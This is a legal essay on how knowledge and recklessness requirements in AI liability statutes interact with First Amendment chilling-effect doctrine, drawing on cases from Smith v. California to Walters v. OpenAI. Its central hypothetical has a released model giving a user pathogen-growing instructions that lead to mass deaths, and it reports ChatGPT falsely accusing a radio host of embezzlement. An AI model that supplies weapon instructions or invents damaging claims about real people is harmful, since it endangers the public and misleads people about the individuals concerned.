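# Knowledge and recklessness requirements in AI liability laws and the First Amendment

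## Free speech law, liability and states of mind

A mental-state requirement, also called mens rea or scienter, makes liability depend on proof of what the defendant knew, intended or disregarded. Most serious crimes have one, on the view that punishment should fall on people who chose to do wrong. In American law, it also protects speech. Since *Smith v. California* (1959), a case about a bookseller, the Supreme Court has required some proof of the defendant's state of mind in several kinds of speech case, because people who fear punishment for an honest mistake also hold back lawful speech. This deterrence is called the chilling effect. Some recent AI bills use similar wording. They would hold a developer (the company that trains an AI model) liable for a catastrophe only if it acted knowingly or recklessly.

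### Damages as government action

The First Amendment provides that "Congress shall make no law … abridging the freedom of speech", and through the Fourteenth Amendment it binds the states as well. It restrains only government, but it can limit damages in lawsuits between private parties, because a state acts when its courts apply a rule of law to award them. The Supreme Court held this in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), rejecting the argument that the amendment did not apply to a private lawsuit. A jury in that case had awarded an elected official in Montgomery, Alabama, $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement that contained factual errors.

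That holding matters to AI companies because they face private lawsuits far more often than prosecutions. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. It argues that civil suits may restrict what chatbots can tell people more than any statute does. FIRE is not neutral, but its premise that civil liability can restrict speech has been settled law since *Sullivan*.

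The protection can defeat even a very sympathetic plaintiff who has convinced a jury that the speaker acted intentionally or recklessly. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), members of the Westboro Baptist Church had picketed near a Marine's funeral with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". A jury awarded the Marine's father $2.9 million in compensatory damages and $8 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to a total of $5 million. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that the father could recover nothing because the signs addressed matters of public concern. His main claim was for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which already required proof that the picketers had acted intentionally or recklessly.

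### Levels of scrutiny and unprotected speech

How strictly a court reviews a law that restricts speech depends on what the law restricts. *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) sets out the current scheme. A content-based law, which targets speech for its subject or message, faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show that the law is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which it survives if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In *Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny because Texas was entitled to keep the material from children and the burden on adults was incidental.

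The most lenient test, rational-basis review, applies to laws that restrict only speech in an unprotected category, meaning a kind of speech that government may restrict for its content. The categories include:

- defamation (false statements of fact that harm someone's reputation)
- incitement (speech directed at producing imminent lawless action, and likely to produce it)
- true threats (serious expressions of an intent to commit unlawful violence)
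- obscenity, fraud, and speech integral to criminal conduct.

States rarely succeed in adding to this list. *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) concerned a Colorado law that barred licensed counsellors from providing therapy that aims to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. A counsellor who only talks with her clients challenged the law. Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment, and that states have traditionally been free to forbid substandard care. The Court held that speech does not become conduct just because a state calls it treatment, and that a new category requires persuasive evidence of a long tradition of regulation. The list does not include dangerous technical information or software output. A legislature that wants to penalise what an AI model tells people must therefore fit the law into an existing category, show that the law restricts speech only incidentally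 to conduct, or expect strict scrutiny.

Two parts of *Chiles* qualify this slightly. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that Colorado's law was an easy case because it favoured one viewpoint. In their view, a law that is based on content but neutral on viewpoint might deserve more lenient review, and a law about mass-casualty weapons would presumably be viewpoint-neutral. The majority also distinguished malpractice suits, in which the plaintiff must prove an injury caused by the defendant's breach of a duty of care. The Court observed that exacting requirements like these may leave enough "breathing room" for protected speech. Malpractice is ordinarily a negligence claim, so on this reasoning, requiring proof of harm and causation can provide some of the protection speakers need without any inquiry into the defendant's state of mind.

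A facial challenge is a claim that a law is invalid as written, whoever the defendant is, while an as-applied challenge concerns only the challenger's own situation. A law is overbroad if it has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications relative to its plainly legitimate ones, and unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people must guess at what it forbids. Overbreadth gives free-speech challengers an advantage. AEI's *NetChoice and the Art of the Facial Challenge* explains that a facial challenger in other fields generally has to show that the law would not be valid under any circumstances. The U.S. Supreme Court still remarked in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that it has made facial challenges "hard to win", and it sent back two cases about social media laws because neither appeals court had weighed the laws' valid applications against the invalid ones. An AI company can instead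 bring an as-applied challenge, as the counsellor in *Chiles* successfully did before Colorado had penalised her.

### The ladder of mental states

The standard vocabulary for states of mind comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Code is not law anywhere, but many states have copied from it, and judges do too. The American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021) reports that the lead opinion in *Borden v. United States* took its definitions from section 2.02 of the Code. *Borden* lists four states of mind in descending order of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability, which the Code calls absolute liability, ranks below all four and requires no culpable state of mind. The Code allows strict liability for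 minor violations, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

The Code applies the state-of-mind requirement to each material element of an offence, which may be the defendant's conduct, the surrounding circumstances or a result. Every developer that releases an AI model does so on purpose, so the dispute will be over its state of mind about the harm.

Suppose that a developer tests a new model before release. In a small share of the trials, testers who disguise their requests obtain usable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. A safety engineer reports this in a memo, warns that a determined user could do the same, and recommends a two-month delay to repair the filter. The executives in charge read the memo and release the model on schedule. Four months later a user follows the model's instructions and kills several hundred people, and the families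 sue. (The Code is written for prosecutions, but civil statutes borrow its words. The families would normally have to show only that their account is more likely true than not.)

Whatever state of mind the law requires, if any, the families must prove causation, meaning that the instructions contributed to the deaths and that the user's own crime does not break the legal link to the developer. Under pure strict liability, they need to prove nothing more. The memo is irrelevant, and a developer that had tested for a year and found nothing would owe the same damages. American tort law has a somewhat milder version, strict products liability, in which the plaintiff must also prove that the product was defective. In many states, proving a defective design means showing that a reasonable safer design was available, so fault becomes partly relevant again. FIRE objects to the whole approach, arguing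 that a model's words are not a product.

Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. The families must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, and that a reasonable developer would have repaired the filter or waited. The memo helps them, because it shows that the danger was foreseeable and that a remedy existed. But they could win without it. If a reasonable developer would have run those tests, one that never ran them is negligent too. (The Code's own definition is narrower than the tort one: it demands a "gross deviation" from reasonable care.)

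Lawyers call this an objective standard, and it is much older than the Code. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) retells the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his property. His neighbour warned him repeatedly that it was a fire hazard, and he answered that he would chance it. The stack caught fire and the neighbour's cottages burned. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgment, but the court rejected this defence because it measured his conduct against the caution of an ordinarily prudent man. Under a subjective standard his actual thoughts would have mattered, but they might not have saved him, because saying he would chance it comes close to admitting recklessness, the next state of mind up from negligence.

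A person acts recklessly when he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The families must therefore prove that the developer was in fact aware of the danger and went ahead, which makes the memo central to their case. Without the engineer's memo, they might well fail, even if the danger was obvious to everyone else in the industry. The risk must also be of such a nature and degree that disregarding it was a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do, considering the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the defendant knew. The developer would answer that the chance of an attack was tiny and the model's benefits large. The Code sets no numerical threshold for a "substantial" risk, and because it refers to the "nature" of the risk, the families could argue that a small chance of several hundred deaths qualifies. A court applying such a law to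 AI would have to decide whether it does.

The Code defines knowledge differently for circumstances and results, and the difference could decide the case. A person knows a circumstance if he is aware that it exists, but he knows a result only if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. The memo makes it easy to prove that the developer knew its model could produce pathogen instructions, but it falls far short of proving that the developer was practically certain people would die. A statute against *knowingly releasing a model that gives such instructions* would therefore probably cover this developer, while a statute against *knowingly causing mass casualties* would not. For existing facts, though not for results, the Code also treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, unless the person actually believes the fact is not so.

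To establish purpose, the families would have to prove that causing the deaths was the developer's conscious object. Nothing in the facts suggests that it was. The user had that purpose, but his purpose does not count as the company's just because he used its tool.

Proof of a higher state of mind satisfies a lower requirement, so a statute that requires recklessness also covers a developer that acted knowingly. If a criminal statute does not specify a state of mind, the Model Penal Code by default requires at least recklessness for each element. The defendant generally does not need to know that the conduct is illegal.

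### Whose state of mind

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the leading modern speech case, the Court required at least recklessness for true threats. The defendant had typed the messages himself and knew what they said, so the dispute was over whether he also had to understand that others would find them threatening. In a footnote, the Court mentioned an easier case, in which someone who delivers a sealed envelope without knowing that it contains a threat is not liable for it.

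Companies that pass on other people's speech are somewhat like that messenger, as was the bookseller in *Smith*, who had not written the book. Congress went further for online services in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Act, which provides that a service is not to "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from a third party. AI developers don't fit well as either authors or messengers, since neither an employee nor an outside author wrote the pathogen instructions. FIRE points out that a newspaper can review every sentence before publishing it, but a developer cannot do this with a model's output. A developer's advance knowledge is mostly limited to how its model tends to behave, and the engineer's memo is evidence of that kind of knowledge.

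The AI system's own state of mind, if it has one, is a separate question. Rane notes that it is difficult to define "intent" in terms of a model's weights and biases, the numbers that training adjusts. The Code's definition of a "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations, but does not mention software. If a model's written reasoning identifies a user's request as dangerous before the model answers, that text is evidence of the company's knowledge only if somebody at the company saw it or had reason to expect it from earlier tests. Courts can often avoid the question of the system's intent when the standard is objective. Rane cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for information its chatbot had made up, based on how customers could reasonably understand the words and without considering the chatbot's intent. Courts cannot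 avoid questions about state of mind this way under a recklessness statute, because somebody must have been aware of the risk.

The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in *Counterman* that a mental-state requirement lets some people who could otherwise be punished go free because the state cannot prove what they were thinking. It also recognized that each more demanding requirement weakens enforcement further, presumably with "diminishing returns" for free expression. The Court accepted weaker enforcement for threats, which belong to an unprotected category of speech. A law about AI catastrophes may fall outside every such category, or may not regulate speech at all. The open questions are whether a more demanding mental-state requirement would make that law safer in court, and how many families with a good claim would lose because of it.

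## How fear of liability suppresses lawful speech

The usual reason for protecting speakers who did not know they were breaking the law comes from the Supreme Court's *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime to keep any "obscene or indecent writing" in a shop that sold books. Eleazer Smith, a bookshop owner, received a 30-day jail sentence over the pulp novel *Sweeter Than Life*, which he had never read, according to MTSU's encyclopedia of the First Amendment.

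California's courts held that the ordinance did not require Smith to know the book's contents, so the prosecution had to prove only that the book was obscene and that it was in his shop. The state's own obscenity statute did require knowledge, but the state appeals court thought the statute still allowed a stricter city law. The court gave the missing knowledge element as one reason why the ordinance was a legitimate supplement to the statute.

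All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction, though they disagreed about why. Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, assumed that the novel was obscene and therefore unprotected, but he was concerned about the other books in the shop. A seller who can go to jail over a book he has not read "will tend to restrict the books he sells to those he has inspected". Lawful books would disappear along with obscene ones, and the state would have indirectly suppressed books it had no power to ban.

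The city compared its ordinance to food and drug laws, which often punish a distributor who did not know anything was wrong with the product. Brennan accepted that those laws are valid. They may lead a nervous grocer to stop selling some wholesome food, but the First Amendment does not protect the sale of food as it protects the circulation of lawful books. The city also warned that booksellers would lie about what they knew. Brennan replied that courts have long experience investigating states of mind, and that the circumstances can show that a seller knew what a book contained even if no witness saw him reading it. He left open what exactly the seller must know.

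### The argument in five premises

Brennan did not number his premises, but the argument needs at least these:

1. A seller who is liable for unread books will stock only books that he has inspected.
2. No seller can inspect more than a fraction of what a shop ordinarily carries.
3. Most of the books that sellers would drop are lawful.
4. Readers would not easily get those books elsewhere.
5. A knowledge requirement would prevent much of this loss and still let the state punish people who knowingly sell obscene books.

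Brennan seems to have known that his claim that sellers will inspect their stock was a prediction. He made it conditional on the ordinance fulfilling its purpose, and in a footnote he cited scholars who doubted that strict liability makes people more careful. A seller might not know about the ordinance, or might carry on as before and treat an occasional fine as a cost of business, although that is harder when the penalty is jail. *Chilling Effect* (Karst 1986) points out that a law can chill only speakers who are aware of its uncertainty, so real chilling occurs mainly among institutional speakers such as publishers. If so, a company with a legal department is easier to deter than a shopkeeper. Yet the U.S. Supreme Court has often described commercial speech (mainly advertising) as less vulnerable to chilling than most speech, presumably because the profit motive keeps advertisers speaking.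 Booksellers have a profit motive too, and in *Smith* the Court said this did not reduce their protection.

The premise about inspection is correct but incomplete. An owner who reads two books a day would need almost seven years to read a shop's 5,000 titles, and new stock would arrive in the meantime. Owners can use shortcuts such as reviews and the publisher's reputation, but under strict liability even a sensible shortcut is no defence if the book turns out to be obscene. Reading the book is no defence either, and an honest reader can misjudge whether a court will call it obscene.

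Whether most of the books that shops stop selling would be lawful depends on how rare unlawful books are and how large the penalty is, and a later calculation shows how lopsided the result can be. Brennan said little about whether readers could find the books elsewhere. Every shop in Los Angeles faced the same ordinance, so all had the same reason to be cautious, but a large chain might have been able to afford screening, and readers could have ordered from other cities. The Court had no evidence on any of this.

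The last premise drew the most criticism, some of it from justices who agreed that the conviction could not stand. Justice Black thought that prison sentences for possessing obscene books burden the press with or without a knowledge element. He argued that if knowledge was as easy to prove as Brennan suggested, legislatures would add a few words to their old statutes and keep enforcing them, so freeing one bookseller would be a "Pyrrhic" victory. Justice Harlan, who wanted a new trial on a different ground, called the supposed difference in effect between this ordinance and one with a knowledge element "more dialectical than real".

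They had a point, since a requirement that juries treat as automatically satisfied protects nobody. But Harlan himself partly answered the objection when he wrote that knowledge may be easy to prove when a book is obviously obscene and very difficult when its character is debatable. If he was right, the requirement adds little to prosecutors' work in clear cases. It gives sellers the most protection for books that are hard to classify as lawful or unlawful, which a cautious seller would otherwise drop.

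### Three fears

In *Counterman*, where it required at least recklessness for true threats, the U.S. Supreme Court gave three general reasons why people censor themselves. They may be unsure whether their words are lawful, worry that a court will wrongly rule against them, or fear the expense of a legal case. A mental-state requirement does not address these concerns equally.

A recklessness standard helps most when speakers make honest mistakes about where the line between lawful and unlawful speech lies. Someone who meant a message as a joke, and never realised that it could sound threatening, may be liable under an objective standard but not under a recklessness standard. Speakers who have doubts are the most likely to stay silent, but the standard protects them less, because having doubts means being aware of some risk. Someone who thinks "this might sound like a threat" and posts the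 message anyway is closer to recklessness than someone to whom the thought never occurred. A speaker who was aware of some risk has to rely on the rest of the definition, under which the risk must be substantial and unjustifiable.

A knowledge requirement also reduces the fear of legal error, because the prosecution has one more thing to prove. Suppose that juries wrongly condemn 10% of the lawful books that come before them, and wrongly find knowledge in 20% of the cases in which the seller had none. If these mistakes are independent, an innocent seller's chance of conviction falls from 10% to 2%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a jury that finds a book disgusting will more readily believe that the seller knew what was in it.

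A knowledge or recklessness requirement does little to reduce legal costs and may even increase them. A plaintiff who must prove what a company's employees were thinking will demand their emails and question them under oath, and the company must pay its lawyers for all of this even if it wins. Insurance is one remedy, which Abraham (2025), in *Free Speech, Breathing Space, and Liability Insurance*, complains that judges and free-speech scholars have almost entirely overlooked. Many speakers have policies that cover both damages and the cost of defending a defamation suit, including a suit they win, so they should fear litigation less than courts assume. But policyholders must pay premiums, and Abraham thinks that some small media organisations probably cannot easily obtain or afford a policy. He does not conclude that courts should fall back on negligence, which he expects would have considerable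 deficiencies.

### A bookshop's break-even point

Some invented numbers show how much these fears could matter. Suppose a shop under strict liability earns $1 on each copy it sells and must pay $10,000 for each copy that turns out to be unlawful. Assume for simplicity that the authorities catch every violation and that the shop cares only about its average profit. If *p* is the chance that a title is unlawful, the shop's expected profit per copy is 1 − 10,000*p* dollars. It will therefore drop any title with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unlawful.

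Suppose a shop stocks 1,000 titles that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unlawful, and it drops them all to avoid liability. On average, its customers lose 999 lawful titles to keep one unlawful title off the shelf.

If liability requires knowledge, the shop pays only when a court also finds that it knew. If the chance of that finding is *k*, the expected penalty on each copy is 10,000 × *p* × *k*. When the shop does not know what a title contains and courts make no mistakes, *k* is zero, so the shop can stock every title, however risky, until somebody tells it. If courts wrongly find knowledge 1% of the time, the break-even point is 1 in 100 and the shop keeps all 1,000 titles. The drawback of the rule is that the unlawful title stays on sale too.

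Legal costs change the result considerably. Suppose every unlawful copy also leads to a case that costs the shop $2,000 to defend, win or lose.

| Rule | Expected cost of selling an unlawful copy | Shop drops titles riskier than |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Knowledge, courts never err | $0 | no limit |
| Knowledge, courts err 1% of the time | $100 | 1 in 100 |
| Strict liability, plus legal costs | $12,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
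| Knowledge, courts err 1% of the time, plus legal costs | $2,100 | 1 in 2,100 |

Without legal costs, the knowledge requirement lets the shop tolerate 100 times as much risk. Legal costs reduce that to less than six times as much, and the shop drops all 1,000 titles again.

The example assumes a penalty for each copy. If the penalty instead applies once per title, profits from a popular book can offset a higher risk of the penalty. A title that sells 500 copies is worth stocking if the chance that it is unlawful is at most 1 in 20, but for a title that sells two copies the limit is 1 in 5,000. This kind of liability would most discourage sellers from stocking books that few people want to read, including those that express unpopular opinions.

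A knowledge requirement also gives a shop a reason not to read doubtful books, because reading one may give it the knowledge that makes it liable. Justice Frankfurter raised this problem in *Smith*. He wrote that the Court obviously did not mean that a seller who insulates himself from knowledge is free to run "an emporium for smut", but he objected that Brennan had given almost no guidance on how much awareness is enough.

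### Schauer's defence and Kendrick's objection

The best-known theory of chilling comes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Schauer argued that laws against unprotected speech are supposed to deter that speech, but they can also silence people who know that what they want to say is lawful, because courts make mistakes and a rational speaker takes that risk into account.

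Under any rule, therefore, some lawful speakers will lose in court and some unlawful ones will escape liability, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Schauer defends the doctrine by arguing that the First Amendment treats wrongly punishing lawful speech as more harmful than wrongly excusing unlawful speech. Courts should therefore let some unlawful speech go unpunished to create a "buffer zone" around lawful speech. Criminal courts make a similar choice when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

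Schauer's argument depends on ranking the suppression of lawful speech as a worse harm than the failure to punish unlawful speech. That ranking is much easier to accept when the unpunished speech is a pulp novel than when it is a set of instructions that may have helped someone kill several hundred people. A court applying Schauer's theory to the instructions would still have to compare the harms, and it could rank them differently.

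Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, calls the conventional theory narrow and empirically weak because it assumes that speakers calculate their chances of punishment. He argues that people who feel uncertain or watched mostly conform to what they take to be the social norm, so they may keep talking but say something blander. If he is right, a mental-state requirement may do little for ordinary speakers, few of whom will read the statute, and would matter more to companies that have lawyers to read it.

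Kendrick's *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect* (2013) makes the most direct challenge to mental-state requirements. She thinks First Amendment law should take chilling into account even though it is hard to measure, but she objects to inferring a particular rule from that concern. A court that imposes an intent requirement has to predict how speakers would behave without it and how much it would change their behaviour, and nobody can observe either directly. The bookshop calculation has the same weakness. If *k* is 10% rather than 1%, the break-even point before legal costs moves from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and there is no good way to find out what real booksellers believe *k* to be.

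Kendrick also argues that chilling cannot explain the requirements that courts have adopted. The government must prove intent for incitement, but knowledge or recklessness about the contents is enough for distributing obscenity or child pornography. To justify this pattern, a court would need to know how much lawful speech each rule saves, and the evidence is not detailed enough to show that.

Kendrick (2014), in *Free Speech and Guilty Minds*, argued that people have strong intuitions against strict liability for speech, and that respect for a speaker's autonomy explains them. Alexander (2016), in *Free Speech and Speaker's Intent*, disagreed, arguing that a speaker's state of mind should be irrelevant to First Amendment protection unless punishing her would chill protectable speech. The dispute could matter in litigation. On Alexander's view, a government could defend a strict-liability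 law by showing that it deters almost no lawful speech, but on Kendrick's view, a defendant who did not know what she was doing might still have a constitutional objection.

### What researchers have measured

Doubts about the evidence for a chilling effect are almost as old as the doctrine. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a defamation case, Justice White dissented partly because he knew of no hard facts showing that libel suits by private citizens stopped the press from publishing the truth. In the 1980s the journalist Michael Massing interviewed more than 150 editors and media lawyers for the *Columbia Journalism Review* and collected many examples of the fear of libel suits affecting the press. Interviews like these show that the fear exists, but editors have an interest in describing libel law as a threat, and a collection of examples cannot establish how many true stories went unpublished.

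Kendrick reviewed litigation data, statistical comparisons, interviews, surveys and economic models and, by Penney's account, found the empirical basis for claims of chilling "flimsy". Penney has since produced some of the better evidence in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), which reports an online survey of more than 1,200 people. The answers generally supported the idea that laws and surveillance deter lawful activity on the internet, and suggested that some kinds of law and surveillance deter more than others. People's survey answers may differ from what they would actually do.

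Penney's study of Wikipedia avoids that problem because it measures behaviour. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), he compared traffic to a set of Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed PRISM, a surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency. Traffic fell immediately by a statistically significant amount, and the long-term trend changed too. Other researchers have found related effects. Penney cites Rosso, Nasir and Farhadloo, who found that use of the privacy-focused search engine DuckDuckGo increased after the same revelations. He also cites a 1980 experiment in which White and Zimbardo tested how the threat of surveillance affected the opinions people expressed about marijuana.

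These studies make it plausible that people cut back on lawful activity when they fear the consequences, but they are weak evidence for the argument in *Smith*. Most of them concern surveillance rather than liability, and the Wikipedia study measured reading rather than publishing. None compares speakers under strict liability with similar speakers under a knowledge or recklessness requirement, the comparison that would be most useful to a legislature.

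### How courts use the doctrine without measurements

Courts rely on the idea that laws can chill speech, even though the data on it are limited. In *Chill*, Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2026) searched a legal database and found 839 Supreme Court cases that mention speech and the First Amendment, of which 110 (about 13%) contain the word "chill." They acknowledge that this is a rough measure. Yet they write that the Court has never set out a test for deciding when chilling is enough to make a law unconstitutional. A challenger who argues that a law is overbroad or vague does not have to show that anyone has kept quiet.

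It is hard to predict how the Supreme Court will respond to arguments that a law chills speech. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists said they were avoiding confidential conversations because the government might be listening. The Court refused to hear their claim, partly because they could not show that anyone was likely to intercept their calls. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state a list of major donors that they already gave the federal tax authorities. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Court had not required challengers to show any actual burden. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky conclude that justices invoke or dismiss chilling depending on the result they want. They favour more protection for speech and think courts should normally strike down a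 chilling law in its entirety.

In *Counterman*, the U.S. Supreme Court referred to the ordinary citizen's "predictable tendency" to keep well away from the line between lawful and unlawful speech. It based this claim on common sense and earlier cases rather than on studies of how people behave. The claim is reasonable enough for threats in general, because a good deal of lawful speech lies close to the line. An angry post or a joke in bad taste, for example, can look like a threat to someone who misses the context.

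The defendant in Counterman v. Colorado, Billy Counterman, had sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to a singer he had never met, creating a new account each time she blocked him. Colorado convicted him under its stalking statute. Justice Sotomayor agreed that the conviction could not stand, but wrote that the case did not require the Court to resolve what the First Amendment demands for threats generally. Critics of the decision go further. They argue that hardly anyone sends a stranger hundreds of unwanted messages by innocent mistake, so a stalking law with an objective standard should deter very little worthwhile speech, and the buffer zone Schauer describes would protect mostly stalkers.

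The critics also object that the doctrine counts only the speech lost to fear of liability. Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, observes that people who fear a speaker will physically harm them also speak less, and speak differently. The singer in *Counterman*, for example, cancelled some of her performances. The Court treated the cancellations as part of the harm that threats cause, but did not count them as lost speech when it assessed chilling, presumably because the First Amendment restrains the government and not a private stalker.

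## Knowledge: what a defendant must have known

A law against "knowingly" doing something is incomplete until someone specifies what the defendant must have known. Billy Counterman knew what his messages to the singer said. He may not have known that other people would find them threatening, and he may never have considered that she would cancel performances because of them. Knowledge of the contents, of their unlawful character and of the harm that will follow are separate facts about a defendant. Knowledge of the contents is usually the easiest to prove, and knowledge of the harm the hardest.

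In a footnote to *Counterman*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished knowledge of a statement's contents from knowledge of its character. Everyone in the case agreed that the state had to prove the defendant knew the contents, so a messenger who delivers a sealed envelope is not liable for a threat inside it. The same is true of a foreigner who passes on a threat in English without understanding the language, a common example that the Court called "fairly preposterous".

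An AI developer often does not even know what its chatbot has said, since usually nobody at the company reads the answers. If a developer tests its model and finds threats in three of 1,000 answers, it has a good idea of how often other answers will contain threats, but it does not know which ones to block. The obscenity cases never dealt with a defendant who had only this kind of knowledge, though recent cases about online services come close.

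### Contents and character after *Smith*

In *Smith*, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether a seller who honestly misjudged a book would have an excuse, and whether a state could sometimes require a seller to investigate further or explain why he had not. The question about investigation still matters because a law that makes AI developers test for dangerous abilities imposes a duty to investigate. Juries may still infer awareness from the circumstances, so a seller who keeps a book under the counter and charges triple for it will have trouble persuading them that he didn't know what was in it.

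In *Redrup v. New York* (1967), a newsstand clerk had sold two paperbacks, *Lust Pool* and *Shame Agent*, to a plainclothes policeman. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case to settle what such a clerk must know to be convicted, but instead decided that the First Amendment protected the books. Justice Harlan complained in dissent that *Smith* had required "some kind of knowledge" of the material's character without defining it, and that the Court had now avoided the question.

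The U.S. Supreme Court partly answered the question of what a defendant must have known in *Hamling v. United States* (1974). The defendants had mailed an advertisement for an illustrated edition of a presidential commission's report on obscenity. The trial judge told the jury that the defendants' belief about whether the material was obscene was irrelevant. The Court approved this instruction. It was enough that a defendant knew the contents of the materials and their "character and nature", even if he did not know that they were legally obscene. Justice Rehnquist reasoned that a defendant could otherwise escape by claiming that he "had not brushed up on the law" (quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hamling v. United States*).

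It is unclear what "character" adds to "contents". Suppose a seller knows what a magazine depicts but honestly believes that the average adult in his town would not object to it. Justice Barrett, dissenting in *Counterman*, thought that *Hamling* allows his conviction, because he need only know what the pictures show, and the jury decides objectively how an average person would react. Justice Kagan replied for the majority that the obscenity cases require awareness of the material's character and "not simply" its contents. She added that *Hamling* had only called knowledge sufficient, so recklessness might be sufficient too. By her account, 64 years after *Smith*, the Court had still not determined the precise state of mind that an obscenity conviction requires.

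The disagreement would matter if an AI company's engineers read a model's answer about a pathogen and wrongly concluded that it contained only textbook information. If a court applied Barrett's approach to dangerous instructions, the engineers would have known enough for liability, because they knew the answer's contents and its danger would be an objective question. Under Kagan's approach, their honest mistake might protect the company.

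The Court kept a knowledge requirement even for material it considered nearly worthless and extremely harmful. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), a Manhattan bookshop owner had sold an undercover officer two films of young boys engaged in sexual acts. The Court held that states may ban child pornography whether or not it is obscene, mainly because producing it requires the abuse of children. It added that, as with obscenity, a state may not punish distribution as a crime without some element of scienter. New York's statute already required the defendant to know the "character and content" of the performance, so that remark did not affect the outcome. Even so, *Ferber* is evidence that grave harm does not by itself remove the need to prove a state of mind, at least in a prosecution for distributing speech.

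*United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994) presented the problem that *Ferber* had avoided. Rubin Gottesman, who ran a video company, sold an undercover officer tapes of the performer Traci Lords made before she turned 18. Federal law punished anyone who "knowingly" shipped or distributed a visual depiction if its production involved a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Grammatically, "knowingly" applied to the shipping and not to the performer's age. On that reading, a courier who delivered a box labelled "film" could be guilty of a felony, as could a shop that returned a customer's developed photographs without looking at them.

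The Court rejected that reading and held that the prosecution had to prove that the defendant knew the performer was a minor. It reasoned that sexually explicit films with adult performers are generally lawful, so the performer's age is what makes distribution a crime. It also wanted to avoid the serious constitutional doubts that a statute with no knowledge requirement would raise. Justice Scalia objected that the majority had rewritten the law, which he would have read as Congress wrote it and struck down. A court may therefore supply a knowledge requirement that a legislature carelessly left out, but the legislature cannot count on this.

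The majority also thought it made sense to place the risk of a mistake about age on a film's producer, who can find out how old the performers are more easily than a distributor can. An AI developer could face the same argument, since it trained the model and can test it more thoroughly than anyone else. But a producer can check every performer's age before filming, whereas a developer can test only a sample of the model's answers.

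### General and particular knowledge

The obscenity prosecutions each concerned identifiable items, such as a novel or a reel of film. An AI company's knowledge is usually more general. Every developer knows that its model sometimes gets facts wrong and sometimes helps people it should refuse. A developer would have particular knowledge if it knew of a specific false answer, or of a specific user who was planning an attack.

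A Georgia court considered the difference in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist had repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT falsely answered that the radio host Mark Walters was "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Walters had no part in the lawsuit, and Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) reports that the real court filing did not mention him.

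Walters sued for defamation and argued that he could prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes his comparison of the company to a "neighborhood gossip" who admits that a story may be untrue and tells it anyway. On this view, OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes are evidence against the company, because they come close to admitting recklessness.

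Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented the company, says Walters had no evidence that OpenAI knew of, or recklessly disregarded, the risk that this particular user would receive false output. That is probably the best answer to the comparison, because a gossip has doubts about the story she is repeating, while nobody at OpenAI had heard the false story about Walters. The judge also found no negligence, which Gibson Dunn attributes to OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors and warn users about them.

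*Walters* is a trial court's decision, so other courts need not follow it, and the plaintiff had an unusually weak case. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that he admitted the answer had not damaged him. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can recover punitive damages. A request would have given OpenAI knowledge of the particular falsehood, and a later plaintiff who sends one and then sees the falsehood repeated would have a much better claim.

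A commentary from AEI (2025) supports the incentives the decision gives developers to warn users repeatedly and invest in more accurate models. Warnings make sense for defamation, since a reader who distrusts the chatbot is less likely to believe a false claim about someone. They would do much less to prevent harm from pathogen instructions, because the victims of an attack never see the warning and it is unlikely to deter the attacker.

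### Knowledge of misuse: *Taamneh* and *Cox*

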